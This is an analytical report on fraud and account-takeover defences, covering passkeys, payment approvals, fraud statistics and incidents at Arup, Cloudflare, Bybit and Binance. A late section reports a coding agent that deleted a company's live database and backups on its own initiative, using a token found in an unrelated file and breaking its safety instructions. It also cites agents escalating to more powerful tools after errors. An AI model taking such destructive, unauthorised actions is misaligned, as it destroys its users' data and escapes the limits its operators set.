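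For the most serious actions, a second approver can help, as with dual approval of payments, but only if they have different information from the first. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a human reviewer to the classifier brought almost no improvement.

For the accounts agent, one employee could phone the supplier on the number already on file and enter the account number the supplier gives. Software would compare it with the account number in the agent's proposed change and show a second employee an "allow" button only if the two matched. The second employee could not approve the thief's account even if they believed the thief's email.

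## What data from deployed sign-in and payment systems show

Some sign-in services and banks publish data on the real attacks they face every day, whereas experiments on approval gates and restricted agents use attacks that researchers planted. The published data also cover far more people than any experiment could.

### Google's login challenges in 2019

Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, summarised a year-long study of attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a sign-in looked suspicious, for example because it came from a new device, Google asked for further proof of identity. The researchers measured how many attacks each kind of proof stopped:

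| Proof requested | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code texted to the user's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

If Google had no phone number on file, it might ask a question instead, such as where the user had last signed in. Such questions could stop as few as 10% of phishing attacks, because attackers can put the same question on a fake page. No user who signed in only with security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

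This order is expected from how the protocols work, since an impostor site can relay a code but not a security key's response. The zero for security keys is limited evidence, because Google did not publish how many of their users the attackers targeted. If they targeted only 30, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. People who choose security keys may also be more careful than most.

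Thomas and Moscicki also explain why Google did not require this proof at every sign-in. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged, and another 34% could not remember their secondary email address. A service that accepts only one strong method will lock out some honest users, which is a major reason weaker methods remain in use.

### Relay attacks in Okta's logs

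Okta manages employee sign-in for other organisations. Its FastPass app, like a passkey, checks the address of the page that requests a sign-in and refuses if the address is wrong. Each refusal may therefore mean that a relay attack had already fooled somebody. Liu (2025), who works for Okta, used these refusals to estimate how often such attacks reach employees. Her presentation at the Black Hat Europe security conference, *Unmasking Organizations' Security Postures*, drew on data from about 3 billion phishing-resistant sign-in events at thousands of organisations over 26 months.

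She first searched the logs for sign-ins that FastPass had refused because of a mismatched address, and found about 44,000, involving 512 different addresses. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because some came from legitimate sites or from companies testing their own defences. Okta therefore classified the addresses in three ways. Its security team compared them with known attack infrastructure. A language model labelled them, but people had to check its work because it invented answers and left addresses out of long lists without any warning. Finally, Okta asked the affected customers, about 20% of whom replied.

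This left 190 malicious addresses and 369 occasions when a user had engaged with one. EvilProxy, a relay kit that criminals rent, accounted for 170 of the addresses and 310 of the occasions.

Each time, a user had tried to sign in through the attacker's page, and the origin check blocked the attempt. In five of the seven EvilProxy incidents that employers discussed with Okta, administrators said they had detected nothing until Okta told them. Seven incidents is a small sample, but it is good field evidence for a control that does not depend on recognising deception, because the sign-in failed even when neither the user nor the company had noticed the attack.

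Liu estimates that each month at least 0.12% of organisations have a user who engages with such an attack. If the affected organisations changed at random from month to month, about 1.4% would be affected in a year. She deliberately kept the estimate low by counting only EvilProxy, and her data over-represent organisations that take security seriously.

The logs cannot show how often attackers get around FastPass, because they contain only attempts that the origin check blocked. If an attacker used a fake page to persuade a user to choose a password and a texted code instead, the check never ran and the attack does not appear in the logs. Okta sells FastPass, so it has an interest in the result. But Liu published the search she used, and Okta's customers can run it on their own logs.

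Her study also shows why Google's figures for codes and prompts are out of date. In 2019, the criminals behind targeted attacks charged about $750 to break into one account, and Google estimated that they threatened one user in a million. Liu cites a relay kit that costs $400 a month and can attack many accounts. Texted codes would probably stop far less than 96% of bulk phishing today.

### How far passkeys have spread

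Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, counted how many of the 100,000 most popular websites offer passkeys, using a list from March 2025. Their program opens each site in a real browser, finds the login page and looks for signs of passkey support, such as a button or a call to the browser's WebAuthn functions.

The program reached 78,198 sites and found passkey support on 9,397, or 12.0%. The paper's conclusion gives 11.3%, which does not match its counts. Support was more common on popular sites, with 20% of the top 100 supporting passkeys compared with 6.9% of sites ranked below 50,000. Of 847 banking and financial sites, 312 (36.8%) supported passkeys.

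The 12% figure overstates support in one respect, because the census counts a site as supporting passkeys if its users can sign in through another company that accepts them. Three-quarters of the 9,397 sites offered "Sign in with Google" or had similar links to Google accounts. Such a site may have no passkey system of its own, and its users are protected only if they have added a passkey to their Google account. The program also missed some support. It failed to detect 20 of 163 sites in a public directory of passkey sites, in several cases because the option appeared only after the user had created an account.

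Sites that offer passkeys don't always implement them correctly. For *The State of Passkeys*, Jannett, Mayer and colleagues analysed 872 sites from PASSKEYS-RADAR, a dataset they maintain that has tracked passkeys on the web since 2021. They then tested 103 sites with a tool that alters WebAuthn messages at each step of the exchange. They found critical flaws on 18 sites that could let an attacker take over accounts, delete users' passkeys or lock users out. In all, 53 sites had at least one flaw rated high severity, and some of these exposed users to phishing.

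The proofs about WebAuthn do not cover such mistakes, so a company that relies on passkeys should test its own server. The results do not show that criminals had exploited the flaws or that half of all passkey sites have them.

In the online survey reported in the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 75% of 11,000 adults in ten countries said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The FIDO Alliance publishes the passkey standards and promotes their adoption, so it benefits from high numbers. The respondents also regularly log in to websites and apps, which makes them more likely than other people to have encountered a passkey.

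Workplace logs show much lower use, though they are from an earlier date. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) reports that 14.0% of employees who signed in through Okta in January 2025 used a phishing-resistant method that month, up from 8.6% a year before. The two results are hard to compare because the logs cover what people did at work in a single month, while the other result counts what people remember ever having set up.

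### Passkeys with a weaker way in

An account with a passkey may still accept a password or a code. None of these sources reports how many such accounts exist, but each provides partial evidence.

Bhardwaj and Sastry report that major services mostly offer passkeys alongside passwords rather than replacing them. The FIDO Alliance surveyed 1,400 people who make decisions about employee sign-in at large organisations. In 57% of the organisations, employees most often signed in with a method that an attacker could phish, such as a password with a code from an app. Only 30% of respondents named a passkey-based method as the most used. In its summary, the Alliance applies the 57% to organisations that have deployed passkeys, but the underlying chart covers all 1,400 respondents, including those whose organisations have not.

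In Okta's data for January 2025, 93.0% of users signed in with a password at least once, and 14.0% used a phishing-resistant method. Only 7.0% never used a password, so at least roughly half of those who used a phishing-resistant method must also have used a password that month. Some may have had to provide both in the same sign-in, which is safe. Others could probably have signed in with the password and a weaker second step.

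Attackers already look for these accounts. Okta's *Threat actors* describes criminals who tried to convince privileged users to unplug their security keys, hoping the system would then accept a weaker method. More recent fake pages show a message that the user's key is defective, so that the user chooses another method. Neither trick works if the organisation accepts only phishing-resistant methods.

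A few exceptions can undo much of the benefit. Suppose 190 of a company's 200 employees can sign in only with passkeys, and the other ten can still use a password. If an attacker sends those ten the vacation-policy email from the UC San Diego Health trial, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them clicks. The company may therefore still be easy to break into, even though it can report "95% passkey adoption".

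### Removing an intruder's passkey

A thief who gets into an account can add their own passkey. In *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested whether people could then lock the thief out. They prepared Google, PayPal and LinkedIn accounts in which a pretend attacker had used the victim's password, added a passkey from an iPhone and left a session open. The 31 participants had to investigate and secure the account on behalf of a friend or client. Fourteen considered themselves highly skilled with technology, and seven were consultants who help abuse victims secure their accounts.

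To secure an account, participants had to remove the intruder's passkey, change the password and make sure the intruder's session had ended. At Google, they also had to remove a recovery email address the intruder had added. Across 59 investigations, nobody completed every step without help from a researcher. Twenty of the 31 participants needed help to identify the intruder's passkey.

Much of the difficulty came from how the services present passkeys:

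- Google labelled the victim's and the intruder's passkeys identically, as "iCloud Keychain". One participant concluded that there was a single passkey that worked on two devices.
- Google's email about the new passkey led to a security check-up that covered passwords, sessions and recovery details but not passkeys. Thirteen people completed a check-up of this kind, and about half of them thought the account was then secure.
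- LinkedIn sent no notice that someone had added a passkey, only a code that the intruder needed in order to add it.
- PayPal and LinkedIn told users to delete a removed passkey from the device that held it. This is unnecessary, and it is impossible when the intruder has the device.

Six participants also believed that changing the password would remove the passkeys, which it does not do at these services.

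The study was small, took place in one US city and used test accounts on unfamiliar computers. The researchers stepped in when someone got stuck, so some participants might have succeeded with more time. But participants knew something was wrong, while a real victim may not look at all. Daffalla and colleagues expect failure rates to be higher in practice. They also found that some people confused passkeys with fingerprints, which gives reason to doubt surveys that ask people whether they have a passkey.

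To recover from a compromise, the owner therefore has to recognise the intruder's passkey in a list where it may look just like their own.

Most participants did not choose between the passkeys. Twenty-two removed all of them, including the legitimate one. This works even if the owner cannot tell the keys apart, so it comes closest to a recovery that does not depend on recognition. It is complete only if the owner also ends all sessions and replaces the password and recovery details. A service could combine these steps into one action. Daffalla and colleagues propose only a checklist that covers every route into the account and shows which steps remain.

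Cutting off an abusive partner's access is not always safe. Several of the consultants warned that a partner who suddenly loses access will know they have been found out and may become violent. An employer has an easier task, since its IT department can cancel all of an employee's credentials and issue new ones after checking their identity in person.

In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after the loss of a passkey. This figure does not cover removing an intruder, which is a different problem.

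### Reported losses from payment fraud

Payment data are cruder, because they mostly count losses without recording which controls the victim had. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received reports of $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. Business email compromise, in which criminals hack or imitate a business email account to obtain a payment, was the second most costly category after investment fraud:

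| Business email compromise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Reported losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Average loss per complaint | $137,000 | $129,000 | $123,000 |

Losses rose by 10% in 2025, but the average loss fell for the second year running. This could mean that companies now stop the largest transfers more often or that more small businesses have started to report, but the totals don't show which.

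The same report counts 22,364 complaints of AI-related fraud, with $893 million in losses, mostly from investment fraud. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* puts AI-related losses from business email compromise at $30.3 million, or 1% of all losses in that category. The true share is probably higher. A victim who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one will not mention AI in a complaint, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI thinks its AI totals may be too low. Even so, the figures are no reason to think that most invoice fraud needs AI, and an ordinary email from a hacked account is often enough.

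The FBI also reports on its Recovery Asset Team, which acts after a deception has succeeded by asking banks to freeze the stolen money before the thief can move it. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. The victims in these cases noticed the fraud and reported it in time for the FBI to act, so the rate for all victims must be lower. Frozen money must also go through further steps before it returns to its owner.

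### Reimbursement in Britain

British data come closer to testing a policy. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a thief tricks someone into sending the money themselves. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) required banks and other payment firms to refund most consumers who lose money this way. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost equally, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026).

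The refund does not depend on the victim recognising the scam, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost (PSR, 2026). The regulator compares this with a 61% rate for 2024 from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. But the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* had warned that its figures are not directly comparable with those from before the policy, mainly because the definition of a scam had changed.

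An independent review by the consultancy Frontier Economics, commissioned by the PSR, found that firms now reimburse 97% of claims that fall within the rules, but 65% of all claims, up from 54%. The two rates differ because only about 301,500 of 438,300 claims (69%) were within the rules.

A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, but the thief still keeps the money. The policy reduces fraud only if the cost leads banks to prevent more of it. Frontier estimates that the policy has done this, cutting losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. UK Finance replied that push payment fraud had risen by 19% in 2025.

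Both can be right, partly because Frontier dated each scam by the payment, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. If a victim sends money to a false investment scheme in August 2024 and discovers the truth in March 2025, Frontier counts the loss before the policy and UK Finance counts it after. UK Finance argues that Frontier's method misses recent romance and investment scams, because many victims have not yet realised what happened. That objection is sound, and the missing scams would make the fall look larger than it was. Frontier also estimated the difference from what would have happened without the policy, so fraud could have risen for other reasons and still be £73 million lower than it would have been.

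The PSR is encouraged that the firms with the most fraud before the policy improved the most. Incentives would produce that pattern, but so could chance, since a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next. Neither the PSR nor UK Finance is neutral, because the PSR is defending its own rule and UK Finance's members pay the refunds.

The estimate also does not show what the banks did differently. They may have held more payments, closed more thieves' accounts or given better warnings. The estimate does not measure the effect of payee-name matching, which many British banks had introduced years earlier.

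### Why totals can mislead

Reported losses depend on three quantities:

R = V × f × s

Reported fraud losses are the product of the total value of payments, the share of that value lost to fraud, and the share of those losses that victims report. A better control should lower the share of value lost to fraud, but published totals give only the product. If payments grew by 5% and the share of losses reported rose from 14% to 14.7%, reported losses would grow by about 10% even if the share of value lost to fraud stayed the same. Reported losses from business email compromise grew by about that much in 2025.

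Small changes in s matter because most fraud seems to go unreported. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that the true cost in 2025 was more than seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The multiple is uncertain and surely differs between a pensioner ashamed of a romance scam and a company that needs a report for its insurer.

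Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while passkeys were spreading, but passkeys may not be the cause. Complaints about business email compromise rose over the same period, and people may have stopped reporting phishing emails that did them no harm.

Organisations that adopt a control early may also be more careful in other ways, so the control may explain only part of their results. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 32% of organisations that had begun to introduce passkeys reported fewer phishing incidents, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have seen a fall anyway.

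The fake pages that tell users their security key is broken are direct evidence that attackers switch to a weaker route into the same account. The evidence that they switch between kinds of fraud is more circumstantial. UK Finance reports significant increases in romance and investment scams, where a name check does little because the victim may knowingly pay an account whose name matches. The FBI's recovery team used to deal mainly with business email compromise but saw more account takeovers and technical support scams in 2025. These changes could mean that criminals are leaving well-protected targets for easier ones, but they also fit the simpler explanation that several kinds of fraud are growing at once, since complaints about business email compromise also rose by 16% in 2025.

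If thieves blocked at one firm move to others, the drop in thefts at that firm overstates the overall drop. Suppose a callback rule prevents ten thefts at one firm, and the thieves then succeed six times at firms without the rule. The first firm records ten fewer thefts, but there are only four fewer overall. Researchers would have to track thefts at the unprotected firms too to measure the overall effect.

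### Comparisons closest to cause and effect

Okta's 369 refusals are the most direct evidence on sign-in. For each one, the log records the false address and shows that the origin check stopped the sign-in, so the inference does not rest on comparing careful organisations with careless ones. Google's study is weaker on this point because different users faced each challenge, but it did record whether real attacks succeeded against several methods in the same period.

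Frontier's review of payments covers a rule that applied across the industry from a date the regulator chose, so the results do not depend on which banks volunteered. But this left few firms outside the rule to serve as a comparison.

The European Union's payee-name check could provide a better test, because the deadline for banks in the euro area was 21 months earlier than for those in other member states. Researchers could compare how redirected-payment fraud changes in the two groups of countries during that gap. Totals for 2025 are of little use for this because they include less than three months of the new check. Researchers would also have to separate frauds that a name check can expose, such as a false supplier account, from those in which the victim knows the name of the person they are paying, and track whether thieves shift to payments outside the scheme.

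A bank could get a clearer answer on its own by delaying first payments to new accounts for a randomly chosen half of its business customers. Both halves would face the same thieves in the same months, so the bank could compare the money lost in each and count the genuine payments that arrived late.

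## Case reports: which controls held and which failed

Unlike loss totals, individual cases sometimes show which message a victim believed or which check somebody skipped. However, much of the detail comes from the victim, a supplier defending itself or a company that sells security products.

### Two impersonated executives

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and stopped doubting. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. (Jagtiani and colleagues put the loss at HK$25 million,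 or $3.2 million, but the CNN headline they cite gives $25 million, which matches the police figure.)

The employee was suspicious and looked for confirmation, as awareness training recommends. But the thieves had arranged the call, so it could not confirm that the request was genuine. The employee later contacted head office and discovered the fraud. A compulsory callback would have required that contact before the first transfer.

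Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, but it has not published the payment rules that applied. It is unclear whether a second person approved the transfers, or whether that person was also deceived. The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so a cap on single payments would have helped only if it was lower than that. A daily limit on payments to new accounts would have been more useful.

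Knowing the person being imitated may not help much either. Jagtiani and colleagues describe an earlier case in the United Arab Emirates, in which a bank manager had spoken to an executive before but still approved a $35 million transfer after hearing an AI-generated copy of the executive's voice.

An impersonation attempt against Ferrari failed in July 2024. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. The executive then received a phone call in which the caller imitated Vigna's voice well, though it sounded slightly mechanical. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

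The question was a better test than the voice, because even a perfect voice clone would not have supplied the answer. But the executive asked it only after becoming suspicious, so this defence depended on recognising the deception. A thief who could read Vigna's messages might also have found the answer. Hanging up and calling Vigna on his usual number would have exposed the impostor without such a question, and a company can require that call for every request of this kind.

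### Stolen passwords at Cloudflare and Twilio

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages with a link to a fake Cloudflare sign-in page. Three of them entered their passwords. According to Cloudflare, the page sent each password to the attacker immediately and then asked for a one-time code, which the attacker could have relayed to the real site.

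Cloudflare required every employee to sign in with a physical security key instead of a one-time code. The key uses origin binding, so a fake page cannot get a usable response from it. The attacker tried the three passwords on Cloudflare's real systems but could not get past the request for a key.

This is unusually direct evidence because the employees were deceived and the attacker used their correct passwords, so only the key requirement was left to stop the sign-in. It held partly because it was compulsory. If the sign-in page had offered a texted code to anyone without a key, the attacker could have chosen that.

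Cloudflare sells security products, including systems for controlling employee access, so the story is good publicity. But Cloudflare also admits that three employees fell for the message, and other companies' experience supports its account. At about the same time, a very similar attack deceived employees of Twilio, a communications company, and the attackers reached customer data. The security company Group-IB linked the wider campaign to almost 10,000 stolen accounts at more than 130 organisations. These cases show that the attack worked against other companies, but they are not a controlled comparison, because Cloudflare and Twilio differed in more than their sign-in methods.

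The keys protected people signing in, but not the credentials that programs use. In November 2023 an attacker entered Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code store using one access token and three service-account credentials. The attacker had obtained them through a breach a month earlier at Okta, Cloudflare's sign-in provider, and Cloudflare acknowledged that it had failed to replace them. The attacker didn't have to deceive an employee, because anyone holding those credentials could use them.

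### Help desks that restored access to the wrong person

Strong sign-in also fails if someone who can replace credentials gives a new one to an impostor. In April 2025 criminals broke into Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, and disrupted its online sales for weeks. The company estimated that it lost about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in by impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. He did not explain exactly what the attackers had asked for or how the affected account was protected.

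In July 2025, Clorox, a US maker of household products, sued Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, for $380 million over an attack in August 2023. Clorox's complaint quotes recordings in which a caller says he has no password and cannot connect, and the help-desk agent gives him a password. According to the complaint, the agent also reset an employee's second sign-in factor without checking who was calling.

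Clorox says that under its procedure, employees were supposed to use a self-service tool, and anyone who could not had to give their username and their manager's name. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity, and that Clorox's own defences were poor. The recordings are good evidence of what the agent did, although Clorox chose the excerpts. They do not establish who was responsible for the damage that followed.

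The procedure was weak even when followed, because an attacker can often find a manager's name on a professional networking site. It also relied on the agent to carry it out. Passkeys would not have prevented the takeover if the same agent could register a new one for any caller. A reset tool could instead refuse to issue credentials, even if the agent fully believed the caller, until the agent had phoned the employee on the number in the personnel records and entered a code that the employee received in that call.

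### Several approvers with the same false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps away from its everyday systems, and moving it required signatures from several people. Each signer used a hardware device that kept their key secret.

The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, because the web page they used to prepare it showed one. The transaction they signed instead replaced the program controlling the cold wallet with one the thieves controlled. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the false display to altered code served by Safe, which provided the wallet software. Safe confirmed that attackers had compromised one of its developers' computers. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

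Bybit and Safe each had a reason to blame someone else, but they agree on how the theft worked. The keys did not leak, and the rule requiring several signatures worked as designed. The rule did not stop the theft because all the signers had received the same false information, like two employees who approve a payment after watching the same fake video call.

The signers' hardware devices could have served as a second source of information because they received the real transaction, not the version shown on the web page. But they displayed it as technical data that was hard to interpret. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said he had not fully checked what his device displayed.

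More signers using the same page would have added little protection. A separate program, from a different supplier and on a different computer, could have checked what the transaction would do and blocked it if it changed who controlled the wallet. Bybit could also have imposed a waiting period on any such change. Both controls would have worked even though every signer believed what the screen showed.

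### From a job interview to Binance's wallets

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole an even larger sum, about $6.34 billion, from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the published detail comes from the company's initial report (Binance, 2026), which it says independent firms will review. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor. North Korea denies responsibility, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

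The attackers made their first attempt in June, when an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But by then the attackers knew what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they contacted another engineer through a genuine recruitment site, posing as a company that wanted to hire him. After interviews with a supposed human resources representative and a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect, as Markovic reports in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026).

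The next steps did not require the attackers to deceive anyone else, so far as Binance has disclosed:

- On 20 October, they used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the wallet engineer they had targeted in June.
- That engineer's computer held a token with permission to deploy containers, which are self-contained packages of software, on Binance's systems.
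- On 29 October, they used his credentials from the other engineer's computer to deploy a container and run their own script.
- The script gave them access to an internal service that signs transactions for Binance's hot wallets. These wallets stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. Binance has not said publicly what the tool could do. It also has not said whether the attackers misled a language model or used access the tool already had, so the case is not yet evidence about prompt injection.

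By Binance's account, the tool helped the attackers reach two computers, and they later used stolen credentials to reach the signing service. Constantin overstates the tool's role in writing that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, notes that the other steps used familiar methods, including an "over-broad deployment permission".

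For the start of the chain, Segal also suggests running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He says this works "whether or not you noticed anything was wrong". His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so this advice does not obviously serve its interests. But the practice has to be compulsory, since an engineer who trusts the interviewer may not bother. A company could enforce it by preventing work computers from running unapproved code. That is difficult with programmers, who run new code all day. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting their work.

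Reporting was also harder than it is for an ordinary phishing email. Segal points out that an employee who reports a fake interview has to admit to looking for another job on a company laptop. He recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting one. He does not know whether this difficulty affected the Binance engineer.

### Which limits on signing would have mattered

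Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, that it had found no evidence that its private keys had leaked. Its main Ethereum wallet used multi-party computation, which divides signing among several computers so that none of them holds the whole key. This protects against someone copying the key, but not against an attacker who can submit a signing request that every computer accepts.

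The signing service therefore needed rules about what it would sign. Binance says the attackers initiated transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process", which suggests that the service did not require every request to come from that process. It could have required proof that a customer had asked for the withdrawal and had enough balance to cover it. That proof would have had to come from a separate system that the deployment token gave no access to, because otherwise the attackers could have forged the withdrawal as well.

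A limit on the total amount leaving the wallets would have worked even if the attackers had forged the requests. Binance's hot wallets began sending money to the attackers at 20:05 UTC, and the last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56. If the service had refused to release more than $100 million in any hour without separate approval, the attackers could have taken at most $400 million over that period, or about 6% of what they took. The $100 million figure is invented, and a real limit would have to allow for the busiest hours of honest withdrawals, because a low one would keep customers from their own money during a market panic.

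In a second kind of transaction, the attackers used the signing service to give their own program the right to move money from a Binance wallet. Like the transaction at Bybit, this changed who controlled a wallet. It did not have to move any money when Binance signed it, so a rule that checked only amounts could have let it through.

In *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, Donnelly (2026) reconstructed the thefts from public blockchain records before Binance released its report. In his account, the program moved about $2.53 billion in a single transaction and a further $823 million afterwards, together more than half of everything stolen. Binance needed a way to revoke the program's permission to move funds, because suspending withdrawals did not cancel it. Revoking it took longer because the key was divided among several computers, which left staff without a single key they could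 use to do it at once.

Refusing to sign such permissions would have blocked this route, but the attackers could still have emptied the same wallet with ordinary payments, as they did with others. Binance therefore needed both a ban on transferring control and a limit on how much could be sent out.

| Limit on signing | What it would have stopped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a customer's withdrawal request | Transactions outside the normal process | Forged requests, if the attackers also controlled the system that issued the proof |
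| Cap on total withdrawals per hour | Most of the money leaving by ordinary payments | Handing control of a wallet to another program |
| Refusal to transfer control of a wallet | Withdrawals that needed no further signature from Binance | Ordinary payments |
| Smaller balances in hot wallets | Any loss above the balance | Theft of the balance, and of any automatic refills |

People cannot realistically approve every payment here. Donnelly counts 18.9 million outgoing transactions from one Binance wallet, and people reviewing that many would soon suffer approval fatigue. They could instead review the rare transactions that exceed a limit or change who controls a wallet. Bybit's experience shows that these reviewers would need a display that attackers could not alter.

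According to Binance's own timeline, an internal alert about large transfers arrived after the first withdrawals but before the attackers took 18,270 bitcoin and gained control of the Ethereum wallet. The alert started a manual investigation. If it had automatically stopped the service from signing, it could have limited the losses.

After the theft, Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Whether they could freeze an asset depended on its kind, because the companies that issue some digital currencies can freeze them, but nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether. Donnelly estimated that the attackers held about $3.33 billion in assets that nobody could freeze.

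These conclusions about signing limits come from an incomplete account. Binance is keeping some technical details confidential and says it is reviewing its signing policy, so it may have had rules it has not described. The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's financial regulator, which oversees the exchange's global operations, is examining Binance's governance, its use of outside suppliers and how it divides funds between hot and cold storage. That review may produce a more independent account.

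### An agent that nobody deceived

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database in April 2026 with no attacker involved. According to a published account by its founder, Jer Crane, he had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. When it ran into a credentials problem, it deleted a storage volume on its own initiative.

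To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The token worked for any operation on PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. One request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, which Crane says took nine seconds. His most recent backup elsewhere was three months old.

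Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive replied that the agent had used a token with full permissions and an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay before deletion. Railway restored the data from its own disaster backups and added the delay to that interface. The two sides disagree about responsibility, but they agree that the token authorised the deletion and that Railway's system carried it out immediately.

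Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it listed the safety instructions it had broken. This is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it reflects the actual cause. It is clearer why the instructions failed, since they prohibited destructive actions but left the agent able to take them.

Nobody was lying to the agent, so better detection of hostile text would have made no difference. Either a token scoped to web domains or a delay on every method of deleting a volume would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. Separate backups would have made the deletion much less serious. The case also fits Yang and colleagues' experiment with 11 models, in which agents often turned to more powerful tools after the limited ones returned errors.

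An approval prompt might have helped, but only if it had named the live database. A prompt that read "Delete storage volume?" could have looked like a routine step in a test environment, which is apparently how the agent treated the deletion.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the person or agent believed | Main control | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Senior colleagues wanted a secret payment | Confirmation by video call | A call arranged by the thieves | Failed |
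| Ferrari, 2024 | The executive doubted the caller | A personal question | Suspicion, then private knowledge | Held |
| Cloudflare, 2022 | The sign-in page was genuine | Compulsory security keys | A key tied to the real web address | Held |
| Clorox, 2023 | The caller was an employee | Identity check before a reset | An agent following the procedure | Failed, by Clorox's account |
| Bybit, 2025 | The transaction was a routine transfer | Several signatures | One web page that all the signers used | Failed |
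| Binance, 2026 | The coding test came from an employer | Malware detection, then the signing service's rules | Recognition of the malware, then trust in internal requests | Failed, with 45% frozen or intercepted |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Deleting the volume would fix a test environment | Instructions to the agent | The agent following them | Failed, with the data later restored |

Of the two controls that held, only Cloudflare's keys would have worked if everyone involved had been completely deceived. Several of the failed controls looked independent but were not. Arup's employee sought a second opinion but got it from the thieves. Bybit required several signers, but they all relied on the same source of information. Binance required several computers to cooperate to produce a signature, but one route into the signing service was enough to obtain one.

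### What published cases leave out

These seven cases cannot show how often any of the controls work, because a control's failures are much more likely to become public than its successes. Suppose thieves make 10,000 attempts against companies that use callbacks, and the callbacks stop 9,900. If half of the 100 successful thefts become public, but only one in 1,000 of the stopped attempts does, readers will hear of 50 thefts and about ten stopped attempts. Callbacks would seem to fail five times out of six, although they stopped 99% of the attempts.

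Successes that become public are also atypical, because a company is more likely to describe an attack it stopped if the story involves a famous executive or a product it sells.

The bias affects causes as well as rates. After a theft, investigators look for the step that went wrong and usually find one, but they rarely check how many other companies have the same weakness and have not been robbed. Binance's experience shows that an over-broad token on an employee's computer can contribute to a very large theft. Many companies probably have such tokens, so this one case cannot show how likely a token is to lead to a theft.

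A single case is more informative when someone observed the control being tested. At Cloudflare, the attacker had correct passwords, tried them and failed at the security key. We can only infer that a callback would have saved Arup's money, but the inference is strong because contacting head office eventually exposed the fraud. The inference that an hourly limit would have saved most of Binance's money is weaker. It assumes that the attackers could not have changed the limit, and outsiders do not yet know which parts of Binance's systems the stolen credentials could reach.
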